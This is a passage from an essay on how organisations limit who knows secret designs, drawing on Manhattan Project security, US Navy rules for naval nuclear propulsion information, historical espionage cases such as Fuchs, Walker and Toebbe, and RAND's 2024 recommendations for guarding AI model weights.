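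These cases support a limited version of Groves's worry. People could infer from public fragments that there was a project and roughly what it was for, and they occasionally worked out an important idea, but there is no sign that anyone got a workable design that way. Groves also wrote that, as far as he could find out, no break in press security had attracted any particular interest. Fragments from inside the project would have been more dangerous, because they contain measurements and dimensions that rumours lack.

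### Administrators and shared files

Some people have access to every compartment even though nobody decided they should be integrators. For example, the Manhattan District's own security division ran eleven branch offices around the country, whose field teams sent their findings to one central office. Another part of the division advised on how secret each of thousands of contracts should be. Someone with access to those files could have learned which firms made what and for which site, which the District had tried to hide by splitting its orders.

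Integrators do not need to understand what they handle. A filing clerk can copy a design as well as a physicist can, and so can a systems administrator who can open every folder on a company's servers. In the example, twenty administrators with access to all ten compartments would raise the number of integrators to thirty and the chance of total loss to 5.8 per cent. An organisation chart would not show this access, so counting the integrators means checking who can open the files.

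Groves avoided part of the problem by writing very little down. "If you put it on paper it became a security hazard," he said in another interview held by the Nuclear Museum. A laboratory cannot work without written records. At Los Alamos the library kept a list of who could see which secret documents, but scientists forgot to lock them up, which left them open to anyone who could get into the room. Night patrols confiscated about thirty a week.

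### Vetting instead of walls

An organisation could also leave its knowledge undivided and try to make each person less likely to spy. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, moved in this direction after the war. According to the history blog Siginthistorian (2022), it started with vetting and had far fewer compartments than its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park, because staff who shared information produced more useful intelligence. Some information was still restricted within GCHQ, and access to its reports could be tightly compartmented outside the agency.

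In the example, vetting alone would have to cut each person's chance of recruitment tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent, to reduce the average loss as much as ten compartments would. Everyone would still know everything, so the organisation would then have an 82 per cent chance of losing nothing and an 18 per cent chance of losing the whole secret. With ten compartments and no integrators, it would probably lose something and almost never lose everything. Which is better depends on whether a rival can do much with part of the secret.

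## How the US Navy limits what shipbuilders and suppliers know

The American naval reactor programme vets people and divides what they may see. The U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2010), a 76-page instruction still in force and known to shipbuilders as OPNAVINST N9210.3, sets the rules on who may see what. The rules apply to Navy staff and, through contracts, even to a machine shop that makes a single valve. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) Safeguarding of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information (NNPI)* (2026) compares the instruction with a general set of cybersecurity controls and reproduces many of its requirements in full.

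### What counts as Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information

Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information (NNPI) is the Navy's controlled category for anything revealing about its reactor plants, from their design to the training of their crews. That is too broad to help a clerk with a sheet of paper in hand, so the instruction contains a test. An item is NNPI if it connects three elements:

1. a direct reference to a naval nuclear plant or its support facilities, such as a ship's name or hull number, a project designator, a ship system identification, the data on a component's nameplate, or a component name that reveals what the part does in the reactor plant;
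2. a system or component that appears on a list in the instruction;
3. technical details or operating conditions, such as a design temperature or pressure.

The item can be a whole file, a photograph, a piece of hardware or one sentence. A sentence that gives the design pressure of a listed pump on a named submarine meets the test. It generally does not meet the test if it leaves out the pressure or does not tie the pump to a nuclear ship. Naval Reactors, the government office that runs the programme, can also declare any other item NNPI.

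The test mostly protects the connection between facts, which makes sense if the worry is that an analyst will piece together harmless details. But it is applied to one item at a time. A foreign service could find the pressure of an unnamed pump in one document and the pump's place on a ship in another, and neither would qualify as NNPI by itself. Under another rule, which covers part of this gap, companies should treat technology developed for uses unique to naval reactors as closed to the public, whether or not it is NNPI, until Naval Reactors decides otherwise.

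For some systems on the list, information about the parts installed in them can also be protected. The instruction exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, parts that the Navy also uses outside its reactor plants, and small pieces such as fasteners, gaskets and resistors. The small pieces are exempt even if the finished component is classified, so a yard can buy gaskets from an ordinary firm without giving it protected information.

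### Why unclassified drawings are still closed to foreigners

Some NNPI is classified, and people need a clearance to see it. People still need a job-related reason to see the rest, known as unclassified NNPI or U-NNPI. Its pages are marked NOFORN, which forbids release to foreign nationals. This marking is compulsory for the whole category, according to the DoD CUI Program's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information*, an entry in the Defense Department's register of controlled unclassified information.

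Classifying all of it would be expensive. In its 1995 review, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program noted that few manufacturers of nuclear propulsion equipment remained and that classified work raised their costs and made them less efficient. It wanted to keep as little classified information at their plants as possible. The middle category lets firms without cleared staff do the work while keeping the drawings out of public view.

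NOFORN excludes even permanent residents of the United States, and a company must notify Naval Reactors before giving access to anyone with dual citizenship. Contract language from NAVSUP, the Navy's supply command, treats a US citizen who represents a foreign government or company as a foreign national. Naval Reactors must also approve each disclosure to executive branch officials outside the programme.

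Citizenship is easy to check but a poor guide to whether someone will sell a drawing. A clearance investigation assesses that risk, but access to U-NNPI does not require one. Need-to-know is therefore the main safeguard for unclassified drawings against a disloyal citizen.

### One drawing on its way to a machine shop

Newport News in Virginia is one of the two private yards that build all US nuclear-powered ships. In a hypothetical example, the yard wants a small firm to machine a valve for a system on the Navy's list, and the drawing is unclassified. The drawing is still NNPI because it shows the hull number and the design pressure.

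The restrictions start before there is a contract. A firm that wants to bid must first agree to protect the drawing, and only the employees who prepare the bid may look at it. Newport News Shipbuilding's supplier memo, *Safeguarding Unclassified Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information (U-NNPI)* (2025), also requires the firm to have a valid need-to-know, a current registration as a government supplier and a recorded assessment of its computer security against a federal standard. The firm must also belong to the Joint Certification Program, which qualifies American and Canadian firms to receive military technical data, although a Canadian firm's Canadian employees still cannot see NNPI. The address where the firm will receive the drawing should match the one on its certification, or the firm should have a good explanation for the difference.

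The firm then signs a security agreement, which it renews every year. Newport News Shipbuilding's agreement, *Access to Unclassified Technical Data*, requires an officer of the firm to certify under penalty of perjury that the firm's answers are accurate, and the yard places no order until it has the form. The firm may use the drawing only for the purpose in the contract. It may copy the drawing only if the job requires it, and never on a copier with a hard drive, presumably because the drive could keep an image.

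The firm must also state on the form whether foreign nationals, or people who represent foreign interests, work on the premises or can enter them. If so, it must have a plan that restricts the technical data to US citizens with a need-to-know. Electric Boat (2019), the other private yard, requires a written plan from every intended recipient of export-controlled data, at every tier of the supply chain, which must cover any NNPI the recipient will get. Electric Boat's *Foreign Supplier 101* counts a foreign IT contractor, auditor or company owner who receives purchase order information as foreign involvement, and warns suppliers to check who will be in the room before a meeting starts.

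The firm must keep the drawing in a locked container when nobody is using it. An ordinary filing cabinet is acceptable if a break-in would be obvious at a glance and no label on the outside hints at the contents. An employee who takes the drawing off the premises must keep it in their possession and may not leave it in a car or hotel room. The firm can send it within the United States by certified mail in a plain opaque envelope, or by fax if an authorised person is waiting to receive it.

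Computers take longer. Newport News Shipbuilding's *Procedure for Obtaining NAVSEA 08 Approval for Processing NNPI electronically* (2024) tells suppliers to apply to Naval Reactors, which Navy paperwork also calls NAVSEA 08 or N00N, at least 90 days before they need permission. The application consists of:

- a letter that names the contracts, the work, the computer systems and the people to contact about security;
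- a copy of the firm's Joint Certification form;
- a security plan that meets both the federal standard and the Navy instruction;
- the firm's plans for fixing known weaknesses;
- any requests for waivers, with the decisions on them.

So the machine shop can file the drawing in a cabinet the day it arrives but may have to wait three months before scanning it. Approval lasts until the system changes significantly. When its last NNPI contract ends, the firm must either tell Naval Reactors, which can then withdraw the approval, or ask to keep the approval for work it expects to get.

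A filing cabinet would not stop an intelligence service, but the rule about visible damage means that the firm should notice an ordinary break-in. The agreement also obliges the firm to tell the yard about any suspected loss and any attempt by an outsider to draw information out of its staff. The damage from a theft is limited because the cabinet holds the drawings of only one valve. This protection weakens as a firm wins more orders, or if a foreign service can break into the computers of many suppliers at once. Much also depends on the firm's own statements about itself. Naval Reactors can audit any computer system approved for NNPI, but a perjury clause deters only officers who would knowingly make a false statement.

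### Subcontractors, visitors and scrap

If the machine shop sends the valve and its drawing to another firm for heat treatment, the subcontract must contain the same protections. For classified NNPI, these protections go into the standard government form that sets out a contract's security requirements. Newport News Shipbuilding's (2025) terms for commercial orders include a separate clause on sending NNPI abroad. The instruction requires approval from Naval Reactors before anyone takes a computer or storage device containing NNPI out of the country.

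Foreign visitors to a site that does naval nuclear work need approval from Naval Reactors or its representatives. The host must obtain it before sending an invitation, partly because withdrawing one would be awkward. Someone must watch the visitors continuously, and the host must keep them away from sensitive areas, materials and staff and ensure that the visit does not disrupt the site's work. If the host cannot meet these conditions, the visitors go to a site with no naval nuclear work or do not come. Entering the propulsion spaces of a nuclear-powered ship requires specific approval from the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. The Department of the Navy does not let even International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors into those spaces.

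These rules would have made the visit alleged at Brest in 1993 difficult for anyone who came openly as a foreigner. They would do less against a foreign officer with convincing American papers, because the yard would treat that person as a citizen. The special conditions for visits also exempt foreign cleaners, maintenance workers and administrative staff who are regularly on site but whose work does not involve NNPI, so the site has to rely on closing off areas and controlling their movements.

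When the job is over, the firm returns the drawing to the yard or destroys it in a shredder that the National Security Agency has approved for classified paper. For hardware, the instruction applies the three-element test in reverse. Before disposing of a valve that reveals NNPI, its owner must remove the nameplate, stock number, tags and anything else that links it to a nuclear plant. If the stripped valve still reveals NNPI, the owner must dispose of it as classified material. Certain reactor components must go to a designated naval shipyard and stay there until Naval Reactors issues a formal scrap order. Radioactive parts may keep their labels, since the controls on radioactive waste are already strict and removing the labels would mean more radiological work. Before disposing of computing equipment, the owner must remove every part that retains data, including memory built into printers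 and copiers.

### Who still holds the whole design

Naval Reactors is a small headquarters with broad authority. Its engineers make all major technical decisions about the reactor plants, write the specifications, and keep representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors to monitor the work. The same office approves foreign visits, disclosures outside the programme and suppliers' computers. The people who decide who may see a detail therefore work in the same office as engineers who know what it would reveal.

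The 1995 review gives some evidence that this breadth is useful. The programme had a single classification guide, with no local versions, and reviewed it topic by topic. Headquarters staff proposed more items for release than the laboratories did, partly because they knew more about what the rest of the Navy was doing. Someone who sees only one compartment may not be able to tell which of its secrets no longer matter.

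Below headquarters, each group's work determines how much it has to know. The descriptions of that work come from the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's 2025 overview.

| Group | Work | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors headquarters | Sets specifications and makes major technical decisions | The whole plant |
| Bettis and Knolls laboratories | Develop new reactors and support existing ones | The whole plant, shared among specialists |
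| Bechtel Plant Machinery | Helps design, buys and checks the major components | All the major components |
| Electric Boat and Newport News | Build the ships | How the components fit together and into the hull |
| Component manufacturers | Design and make major components | Their own component and what it connects to |
| Ships' crews | Operate and maintain the plant | How the whole plant behaves, but not how to design one |

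The whole design therefore exists in several places. In 1995 each laboratory picked reviewers for the classification guide who averaged more than 25 years in the programme. Their specialities included reactor design, shielding, acoustics and propulsion machinery. They could see any material they needed and consult any expert in their laboratory, and had few questions they could not answer internally. A foreign service with good sources at Bettis or Knolls would have had little need to collect valve drawings from machine shops.

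There seems to be no public count of how many people at these places can see everything. The two laboratories employ nearly 8,000 people, but the number with full access there is surely far lower, since that total includes technicians and support staff.

NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003), part of a study of how the Navy keeps its submarines safe, described the Navy's long relationships with three prime contractors and a fairly small number of critical suppliers. A small group is easier to supervise, but each firm in it is a more obvious target for foreign intelligence, and a manufacturer that has supplied the programme for decades has had that long to accumulate drawings.

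The crews are the clearest exception to narrow need-to-know. The calutron operators at Oak Ridge turned knobs without knowing what they were making, but the Navy teaches its reactor operators reactor physics and thermodynamics and requires them to learn every system in the plant. It does so because Hyman Rickover, the admiral who founded the programme, believed that operators must understand why they do something as well as what to do. A ship at sea has no scientists or design engineers to consult. More than 158,000 people have qualified as operators since the first crew began training in 1952. Their knowledge would help a foreign navy run a plant more than it would help it design a core, and the 1995 review counted training and maintenance among the things such a navy would want to learn about.

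France divided the work on the Charles de Gaulle in a broadly similar way. American shipyards, like the yard at Brest, have to join the parts, so they are still good places to spy despite the supplier rules.

### How the United States gave Britain a complete plant

The ban on releasing NNPI to foreigners has an exception for approved agreements between governments. The United States made such an agreement with Britain long before the current instruction. The *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959), signed on 3 July 1958, allowed an American company to sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant, together with the classified information Britain needed to design, manufacture and operate it. Britain could also buy replacement cores and enriched uranium for ten years. President Eisenhower approved the transfer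 after considering the security safeguards.

Britain had been trying to build its own reactor. *United Kingdom Submarine Nuclear Propulsion* (Jones, 2021) describes how British designers, short of enriched uranium, spent the early 1950s on a gas-cooled design with a core 18 feet across, when they believed the American core was six feet across. The planned submarine grew from about 2,500 tons to 4,500 to carry the reactor. The designers turned to pressurised water in 1955, but American law had cut off nuclear exchanges in 1946, so they gathered what they could from congressional reports, press releases and published material on the Shippingport power station.

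In January 1958 Rickover suggested that Britain buy a finished plant, partly because British questions were taking up his staff's time. The Admiralty chose the S5W, the reactor of the submarine USS Skipjack, and the American manufacturer Westinghouse supplied the machinery under a contract with Rolls-Royce. The Engineer reported in October 1960 that the purchase had allowed Britain to launch HMS Dreadnought, its first nuclear submarine, far earlier than it otherwise could have.

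The agreement allowed people in a second country to know the design, but it still restricted access. Britain could not lower its security standards below those of 1958. Either government could specify which categories of people had access to what it supplied. Neither could pass the other's secrets to a third country without permission, unless the other had said that country already had them.

Rickover also limited how long the exchange lasted. In the Naval Submarine League's *Submarine Technology Symposium Banquet Speech*, a British speaker recalled the admiral's view that Britain must own its design and become self-reliant. Britain received the plant and training for its operators, and then the exchange on propulsion essentially stopped. According to the speech, the agreement also kept US Navy personnel out of the reactor and propulsion compartments of British submarines. Britain went on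 to develop its own cores from the American design. Ending the exchange probably gave the United States some protection as well, because a spy in the British programme could have passed on the design of the S5W but not those of later American reactors.

That protection has since become weaker. Jones dates the return of cooperation to the mid-1990s, when the two navies began to exchange senior engineers, but the British speaker dated the real revival to 2000. The newest British reactor, PWR3, contains elements of the Virginia-class reactor. The UK Defence Journal's *US technology runs deep in Dreadnought programme* reports that about forty Americans now work in Britain to support the new reactor plant, and that the British defence ministry pays for this.

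Jack Edwards, a senior scientist on the original British project, later said he was convinced that Britain would have built a nuclear submarine without the 1958 transfer, but about two years later and not as good as Skipjack. He may have been generous to his own team. His estimate also applies to a country that already had reactor engineers, a uranium enrichment plant and a firm like Rolls-Royce. A state without them would have needed much longer to catch up on its own, but could also have done less with the drawings.

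## How naval and nuclear secrets were lost

A firm can follow every rule for storing and mailing secret drawings and still employ someone who sells them. Several people with legitimate access to naval or nuclear secrets sold them or gave them away. Court papers, official reports and later research show what these people had access to, which is some evidence of whether dividing knowledge reduced the loss.

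### Two physicists and a machinist at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the United States with the British wartime mission. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of the U.S. Congress, 1951) reports that the Manhattan District accepted Britain's assurances about him without further inquiry. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and was one of three Britons with complete access to the research. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he had access to everything about the bomb. Groves had put uranium production and bomb design in separate compartments, but Fuchs learned about both by changing jobs.

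Fuchs had volunteered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942, according to the National Archives in London. In America he passed on calculations and measurements in writing through a courier, Harry Gold. In his confession, part of which appears in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that the worst thing he had done was to reveal the principle of the plutonium bomb. He dated his last handover to February or March 1949. The joint committee thought that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, and that he had done by far the most damage. (One of the others, the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, had fled to the Soviet Union, but the committee accepted that he might not have spied before then.)

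American codebreakers identified Fuchs by reading Soviet messages from 1944. AFSA (1950), the codebreaking agency of the US armed forces, dated the identification to August 1949. The British investigation then produced no evidence of its own, and his conviction rested entirely on his confession.

Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was a teenager when he offered to help the Soviet Union in 1944. He described in detail the plutonium bomb and several ways to purify plutonium. Hall was much more junior than Fuchs, but the laboratory let its scientists discuss the whole weapon, and he had the training to follow the discussion. Neither man seems to have known about the other, so Soviet scientists could compare two independent accounts of the same bomb. The codebreakers identified Hall too. He admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government never charged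 him.

David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, worked as a machinist on moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses, the specially shaped blocks of explosive that squeezed the plutonium evenly. He did not know he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife told him, and she had learned it from Americans working for Soviet intelligence. Keeping workers ignorant protects a secret less well once the other side knows more than they do, because a recruiter can tell them what to look for.

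Greenglass gave Gold sketches, written descriptions and a list of colleagues who might also be willing to spy. But he could not supply a mathematical formula for the lenses when a Soviet official asked for one. Gold later suggested visiting Greenglass again on a trip to see Fuchs, but Gold's superior said it was not worthwhile. The joint committee ranked Greenglass the least effective of the four spies it assessed, although he may have confirmed parts of what Fuchs reported and added practical details about the moulds that Fuchs did not know.

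The contrast suggests that someone who holds only fragments does less harm, but compartmentalization may not be the main reason. Greenglass's own testimony indicated that he had picked up information far beyond his assigned duties, so his work was not well compartmentalized. He did not know enough physics to make use of what he heard. A physicist in the same job would probably have given away much more.

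The same difficulty affects the committee's figures for the whole project. The committee estimated that about 200,000 people had taken part and that only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information of vital importance. It credited this partly to compartments and partly to the average employee not understanding the main secrets. All four people on its list belonged to the few hundred. If there were 400 such people, the chance that four spies drawn at random from the workforce would all come from that group is about 1 in 60 billion. Either Soviet intelligence concentrated on well-placed people or investigators mostly found the spies who mattered, and both are likely.

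Some of those people learned about other sites as visitors. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist based in Montreal, visited the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago three times and came to understand several problems that engineers had overcome in building the Hanford reactors. He gave a Soviet officer uranium samples and a written report on what he knew. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in 1945 with papers that exposed May.

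### A filing clerk at Portland

Britain's Admiralty Underwater Weapons Establishment, at Portland in Dorset, lost secrets through two people in modest jobs. Harry Houghton was a former sailor who had worked for the naval attaché in Warsaw, where he traded on the black market. Ethel Gee was a filing clerk who had left school at 15. Her job gave her access to top secret documents on underwater warfare and the nuclear submarine HMS Dreadnought.

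Houghton and Gee took documents to Konon Molody, a Soviet officer posing as a Canadian businessman in London. Molody reduced them to microdots, photographs about the size of a full stop, and gave them to Morris and Lona Cohen, an American couple living under false names. Lona Cohen had earlier carried Hall's information out of New Mexico. The ring operated from 1953 until the police arrested all five members in January 1961.

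In 1959 a Dorset policeman, Leonard Burt, noticed that Houghton was living beyond his means and reported him to MI5, the British security service. Separately, a Polish intelligence officer told the CIA that the Soviet Union had a source in the Admiralty's underwater work. It is not clear how far MI5 would have got with only the policeman's report. Houghton's wife had voiced her suspicions years earlier, but officials attributed them to an unhappy marriage.

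Keeping technical knowledge from Gee was no protection, because her job was to handle the documents and she could remove a file about sonar without understanding it. The limits of the establishment's own work probably did help protect the design of Dreadnought's American reactor. The establishment dealt with underwater weapons and detection, so it had little reason to hold that design, and there is no public sign that the ring obtained it.

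### Cipher keys that opened other secrets

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in 1967. The Navy sent its ships a continuous coded broadcast so they could receive orders without transmitting and revealing their position. One of the machines it used for this was the KW-37. To read the broadcast, a ship needed the machine and that day's key, a pattern of holes in a punched card that was the same for every ship in the network.

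People who design cipher systems generally assume that an enemy will eventually capture a machine. In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, with cipher equipment on board. The Navy issued new keys and kept using the KW-37. That was reasonable as long as the keys were safe, but Walker was already selling them.

Need-to-know gave little protection against the theft of cipher keys. Suppose a network carries 500 messages a day, each meant for ten people. An officer who passes on the messages he receives exposes only a few of them, but a clerk who photographs the day's key exposes all 500, including messages he has never seen and would not understand. A month of keys would expose 15,000 messages, and the clerk could carry the photographs out in a pocket. By a common estimate, Walker's ring allowed the Soviet Union to read more than a million messages.

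Each key worked only for a certain period and network, so the Soviet Union needed a constant supply. Walker lost his own access to keys when he retired from the Navy in 1976, but he had recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, who was also a Navy communications specialist and could still get them. Walker's brother and son later gave him other documents. A two-person rule, which prevents anyone from handling key material alone, would have made the first thefts harder, because Walker would have had to deceive or recruit a colleague. But he later found accomplices, which suggests that such a rule might not have stopped him for good.

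The Navy had not caught Walker when his former wife, who had known about the spying for years, reported him to the FBI in late 1984. Agents arrested him the following May. A court sentenced Whitworth to 365 years in prison.

### Five thousand sheets of reactor data

Jonathan Toebbe worked in the reactor engineering division of Naval Reactors and had also been assigned to the Bettis laboratory. His division dealt with noise, vibration and resistance to shock, which concern many parts of a reactor plant. On 1 April 2020 he mailed a sample of Restricted Data to a foreign government and asked it to forward the letter to its military intelligence agency.

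In a later message, which the FBI agent Van Tromp (2021), in *Criminal Complaint*, reproduced with the secret parts removed, Toebbe listed what he had for sale. It included:

- a 374-page design summary;
- 1,032 sheets of drawings;
- 7,919 pages of analysis predicting how the equipment would behave, with the assumptions behind it;
- 1,940 sheets of diagrams, operating procedures and maintenance instructions for crews.

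He had printed the summary and the analysis four pages to a sheet, which brings the total to about 5,050 sheets. This matches his offer to deliver 51 packages for $5 million, with 100 sheets in all but the last. He wrote that he had taken the material past security checkpoints a few pages at a time over several years. At five sheets per working day, this would have taken more than four years.

The need-to-know rule did keep some information from him. He had not obtained the parts of the summary that covered heavy equipment because he had "no plausible reason" to request them for his job. For some other projects he had only summaries. He assured the buyer that the missing sections were unimportant, but he had a motive to say so because he was trying to make a sale. The rule seems to have worked when he would have had to make an unusual request. It did much less to limit the documents he received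 in the ordinary course of his work, which included drawings, calculations and a crew manual.

Other precautions also failed to reveal him. The government renewed his top secret clearance on 25 March 2020, a week before the postmark on the package. He had been trained on the warning signs of an insider and wrote that he had taken care not to show any. People who intend to steal secrets have more reason than most to look careful, and the joint committee had noticed that Fuchs and Pontecorvo both had a reputation for obeying security rules scrupulously.

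The FBI learned of the theft because the foreign government, which had received the sample package in April 2020, gave it to the FBI's attaché in that country in December. An undercover agent then posed as the buyer and paid Toebbe $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Agents watched him leave a memory card inside half a peanut butter sandwich in June 2021 and arrested him and his wife, Diana, that October. The court sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison and Diana, who had acted as a lookout, to more than 21, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*.

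*United States v. Diana Toebbe* (Niemeyer, 2023) recounts that a Navy vice admiral told the court an adversary could use the information to harm or disable American submarines. As far as is publicly known, the only material to reach a foreign government was the first sample, which it held for about eight months. Toebbe had the rest ready to sell but happened to approach a government that chose to help the FBI.

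### A contractor's documents on the Scorpène

The Scorpène is a French diesel-electric submarine. In 2005 its builder, DCNS, agreed to transfer the technology to a state-owned yard in Mumbai, which would build six for the Indian Navy. In August 2016 The Australian newspaper published extracts from leaked documents on these submarines. The leak totalled 22,400 pages, according to RSIS (2016), a school of international studies in Singapore.

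The most detailed explanation of the leak comes from an unnamed French government source quoted by Reuters in Fortune's *France and India Claim Submarine Data Leak Is No Big Security Problem* (2016). The source thought a subcontractor had probably stolen the documents in 2011, when he lost his job while providing training in India. India's defence minister had called the leak "a case of hacking", according to a headline in The Quint. According to Defense News' *Submarine data leak roils three governments* (2016), DCNS said the French authorities were still investigating who was responsible, so the subcontractor's role is likely but unproven.

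Officials also disagreed with the newspaper about the harm. The French source said the documents were unclassified and explained how to operate the submarines, but not how to build or detect them. The Quint reported that they were marked "Restricted Scorpene India". Both may be right, because France uses its restricted marking for information below its classified levels, much as the US Navy protects unclassified reactor drawings. The Indian defence ministry saw no security risk because the newspaper had blacked out the vital figures in the extracts it published, but other people could have seen the full documents during the previous five years. When French officials played down the leak, France had a $38 billion submarine contract with Australia to protect.

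If the source was right, the subcontractor's job helps to explain the size of the loss. Someone who trains a crew has to understand much of the submarine, and so has access to a large set of documents even under a need-to-know rule. The French government planned to change its procedures for employees going to Australia so that no one person could access so many. This would limit how much one person could steal, though the crew's instructors would still collectively need the material.

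### How the cases came to light

The table gives the approximate time between the first known loss and the discovery of the person or leak.

| Case | Source of access | Time to discovery | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Research on uranium enrichment and the bomb | 7 years | Decoded Soviet messages |
| Hall | Research on the bomb | 6 years | Decoded Soviet messages |
| Greenglass | Machining moulds | 5 years | Gold, whom Fuchs had described to the FBI |
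| Nunn May | Research and visits to Chicago | Under a year | Soviet defector |
| Portland ring | Filing and clerical work | 6 to 7 years | Local policeman and Polish intelligence officer |
| Walker | Handling cipher keys | 17 years | Former wife |
| Toebbe | Reactor engineering | Several years of copying, then 8 months | Foreign government |
| Scorpène | Probably crew training | 5 years | Newspaper |

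None of these cases began with a routine internal check such as a clearance review, a search at the gate or an audit of documents. The closest was the report by the Dorset policeman, who did not work for the establishment. Five of the eight leads came from the other side, through its messages, its officers or the government that received the package. The Soviet Union generally kept its important sources apart, but it used Gold as a courier for both Fuchs and Greenglass, so the discovery of Fuchs led investigators to Greenglass. Hall used other couriers, so Gold could not give him away.

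This favours dividing knowledge in advance. An organisation that takes six or seven years to find a spy cannot rely on discovery to limit the loss, whereas compartments limit it even if nobody suspects the spy. But public cases probably make internal checks look less effective than they are, because someone caught by a guard with a drawing in their bag may be dismissed without the case reaching a court or a newspaper.

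The people in these cases were also nearly all insiders. The joint committee concluded from the atomic cases that vetting people was more important than physical barriers or document control, since nobody had broken in by force. It was right about where the danger came from, but the same cases give little reason for confidence in vetting. Its conclusion also predates computer networks. Hackers who copy designs from abroad are rarely tried, so a collection of trials will contain too few intruders. An intelligence officer posing as an inspector, as in the unproven Brest story, would be part insider and part intruder, with permission to enter but under a false identity.

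Recent American prosecutions fit this pattern. In April 2024 a court martial found Chief Petty Officer Bryce Pedicini guilty of attempted espionage (Correll, 2024, *Navy chief found guilty of attempted espionage*). Pedicini specialized in Aegis, the combat system of many American warships (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *Inside the trial of a former chief convicted of attempted espionage*). In January 2026 a court sentenced another former sailor for espionage (Canyon News, 2026, *Former US Navy Sailor Sentenced For Espionage*).

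Breadth of access seems to have mattered more than rank. Fuchs and Toebbe had broad access because their work required it, and Gee and Walker had it because they handled other people's secrets. Understanding the material mattered a great deal at Los Alamos, where a spy might have to explain an idea or answer a question, but it mattered little to someone copying a file or a cipher key.

### The spies nobody has found

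In August 1950 AFSA reported that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the Soviet ring that had spied on the atomic project. But Hall and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who had also spied at Los Alamos, were still free. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, an informant led the FBI to Seborer in 1955, but he had already emigrated to the Soviet Union. Until 1995, the public knew of only two spies at the laboratory, Fuchs and Greenglass. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified Seborer as the fourth.

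The laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging spy, so finding Seborer raised the number of known spies more than the estimate of the harm. But Los Alamos is probably the best researched of these sites, and even with decoded Soviet messages and FBI files, historians took nearly 70 years to extend the list of known spies from two to four. Few people have been able to study a modern reactor laboratory or shipyard in the same way.

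The known cases therefore cannot show how often compartments succeed. The eight cases in the table would imply a total of 16 if security services eventually expose half of all spies, or 80 if they expose one in ten, and the cases do not show which is closer. They are also few and varied. Before the Toebbes, the FBI's behavioural analysts had gone at least ten years without being able to interview both spouses in a husband-and-wife espionage case.

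An undiscovered theft looks exactly like a secret that stayed safe, which makes it hard to show that navies kept their design secrets by limiting what each person knew. A rival's sudden technical progress might be a clue to a theft, but it could also come from the rival's own research.

The record also leaves out the successes of compartmentalisation. A machinist whose sketches are useless to a foreign service may never come to anyone's attention, and a recruiter may not bother to approach a clerk who sees only invoices. The joint committee thought that Soviet intelligence had largely ignored the ordinary workers on the atomic project. If compartments made nearly 200,000 people not worth recruiting, that was a much larger success than any in the espionage cases, though most of those people would have lacked the knowledge to explain a bomb to a Soviet physicist even without compartments.

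## Protecting model weights as a single file

A spy such as David Greenglass, who machined moulds for the atomic bomb, could give away only pieces of a design. The Soviet Union still needed physicists to make sense of them and an industry to build a bomb. A file of model weights is complete, so anyone who copies it and has enough computers can run the model without understanding how it works.

Dividing knowledge among a laboratory's staff therefore does little to protect the file. Suppose a company splits its researchers into ten teams, none of which knows how the others' parts of the training work. A technician outside these teams who can read the storage server could still copy the whole model with one command. A chief scientist who understands the whole model could pass on a great deal of know-how, but could not hand over the file without access to it. In terms of the earlier ten-compartment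 example, everyone who can copy the weights is an integrator. So is every program that can copy them, such as backup software, because an attacker who takes over the program gets the same access.

RAND's 2024 report focused on weights partly because the ability to copy them can be limited to a few people. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and they can memorize it. Most people who work with the weights only need to run the model, which they can do without reading the weights themselves.

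### Custody of keys, plutonium and weights

Like model weights, the cipher keys that John Walker sold were useful regardless of what the thief knew, since they opened messages he had never seen. Plutonium is similar, because a bomb-maker can use it even if the thief knows no physics. Owners protect such items through custody, which means keeping them in as few places as possible, recording who accesses them, and trying to ensure that nobody can remove them alone.

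| | Plutonium | Cipher key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a theft | Some is missing | None, if the thief copied it | None, if the thief copied them |
| Size | Kilograms | Small enough to write on a card | Terabytes |
| What the thief still needs | A bomb design and a workshop | A cipher machine and intercepted messages | Computers |
| How long the stolen item is useful | Indefinitely | For messages sent under that key | Until better models are easy to get |

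A nuclear plant can detect missing plutonium by weighing its stock and comparing the result with its records. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so a laboratory cannot detect a theft by counting its files and has to control copying instead. A navy that suspects someone has sold a cipher key can issue a new one, but training a new model does not disable the stolen copy on the thief's computers. According to RAND, which cited news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

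A laboratory's main advantage over the owner of a cipher key is the size of what it has to guard.

RAND's most ambitious recommendation was to develop a device that would hold a model's weights and answer requests without being able to output the weights. It would be similar to the hardware security modules that some root certificate authorities use to guard their secret keys. These authorities are organisations whose digital signatures let a web browser check that a site is genuine. They need their keys constantly, but nobody may see them. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that keeps the key inside and signs documents on request. RAND thought a similar device for AI would be far more robust than its other suggestions.

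### Fewer copies and narrower access

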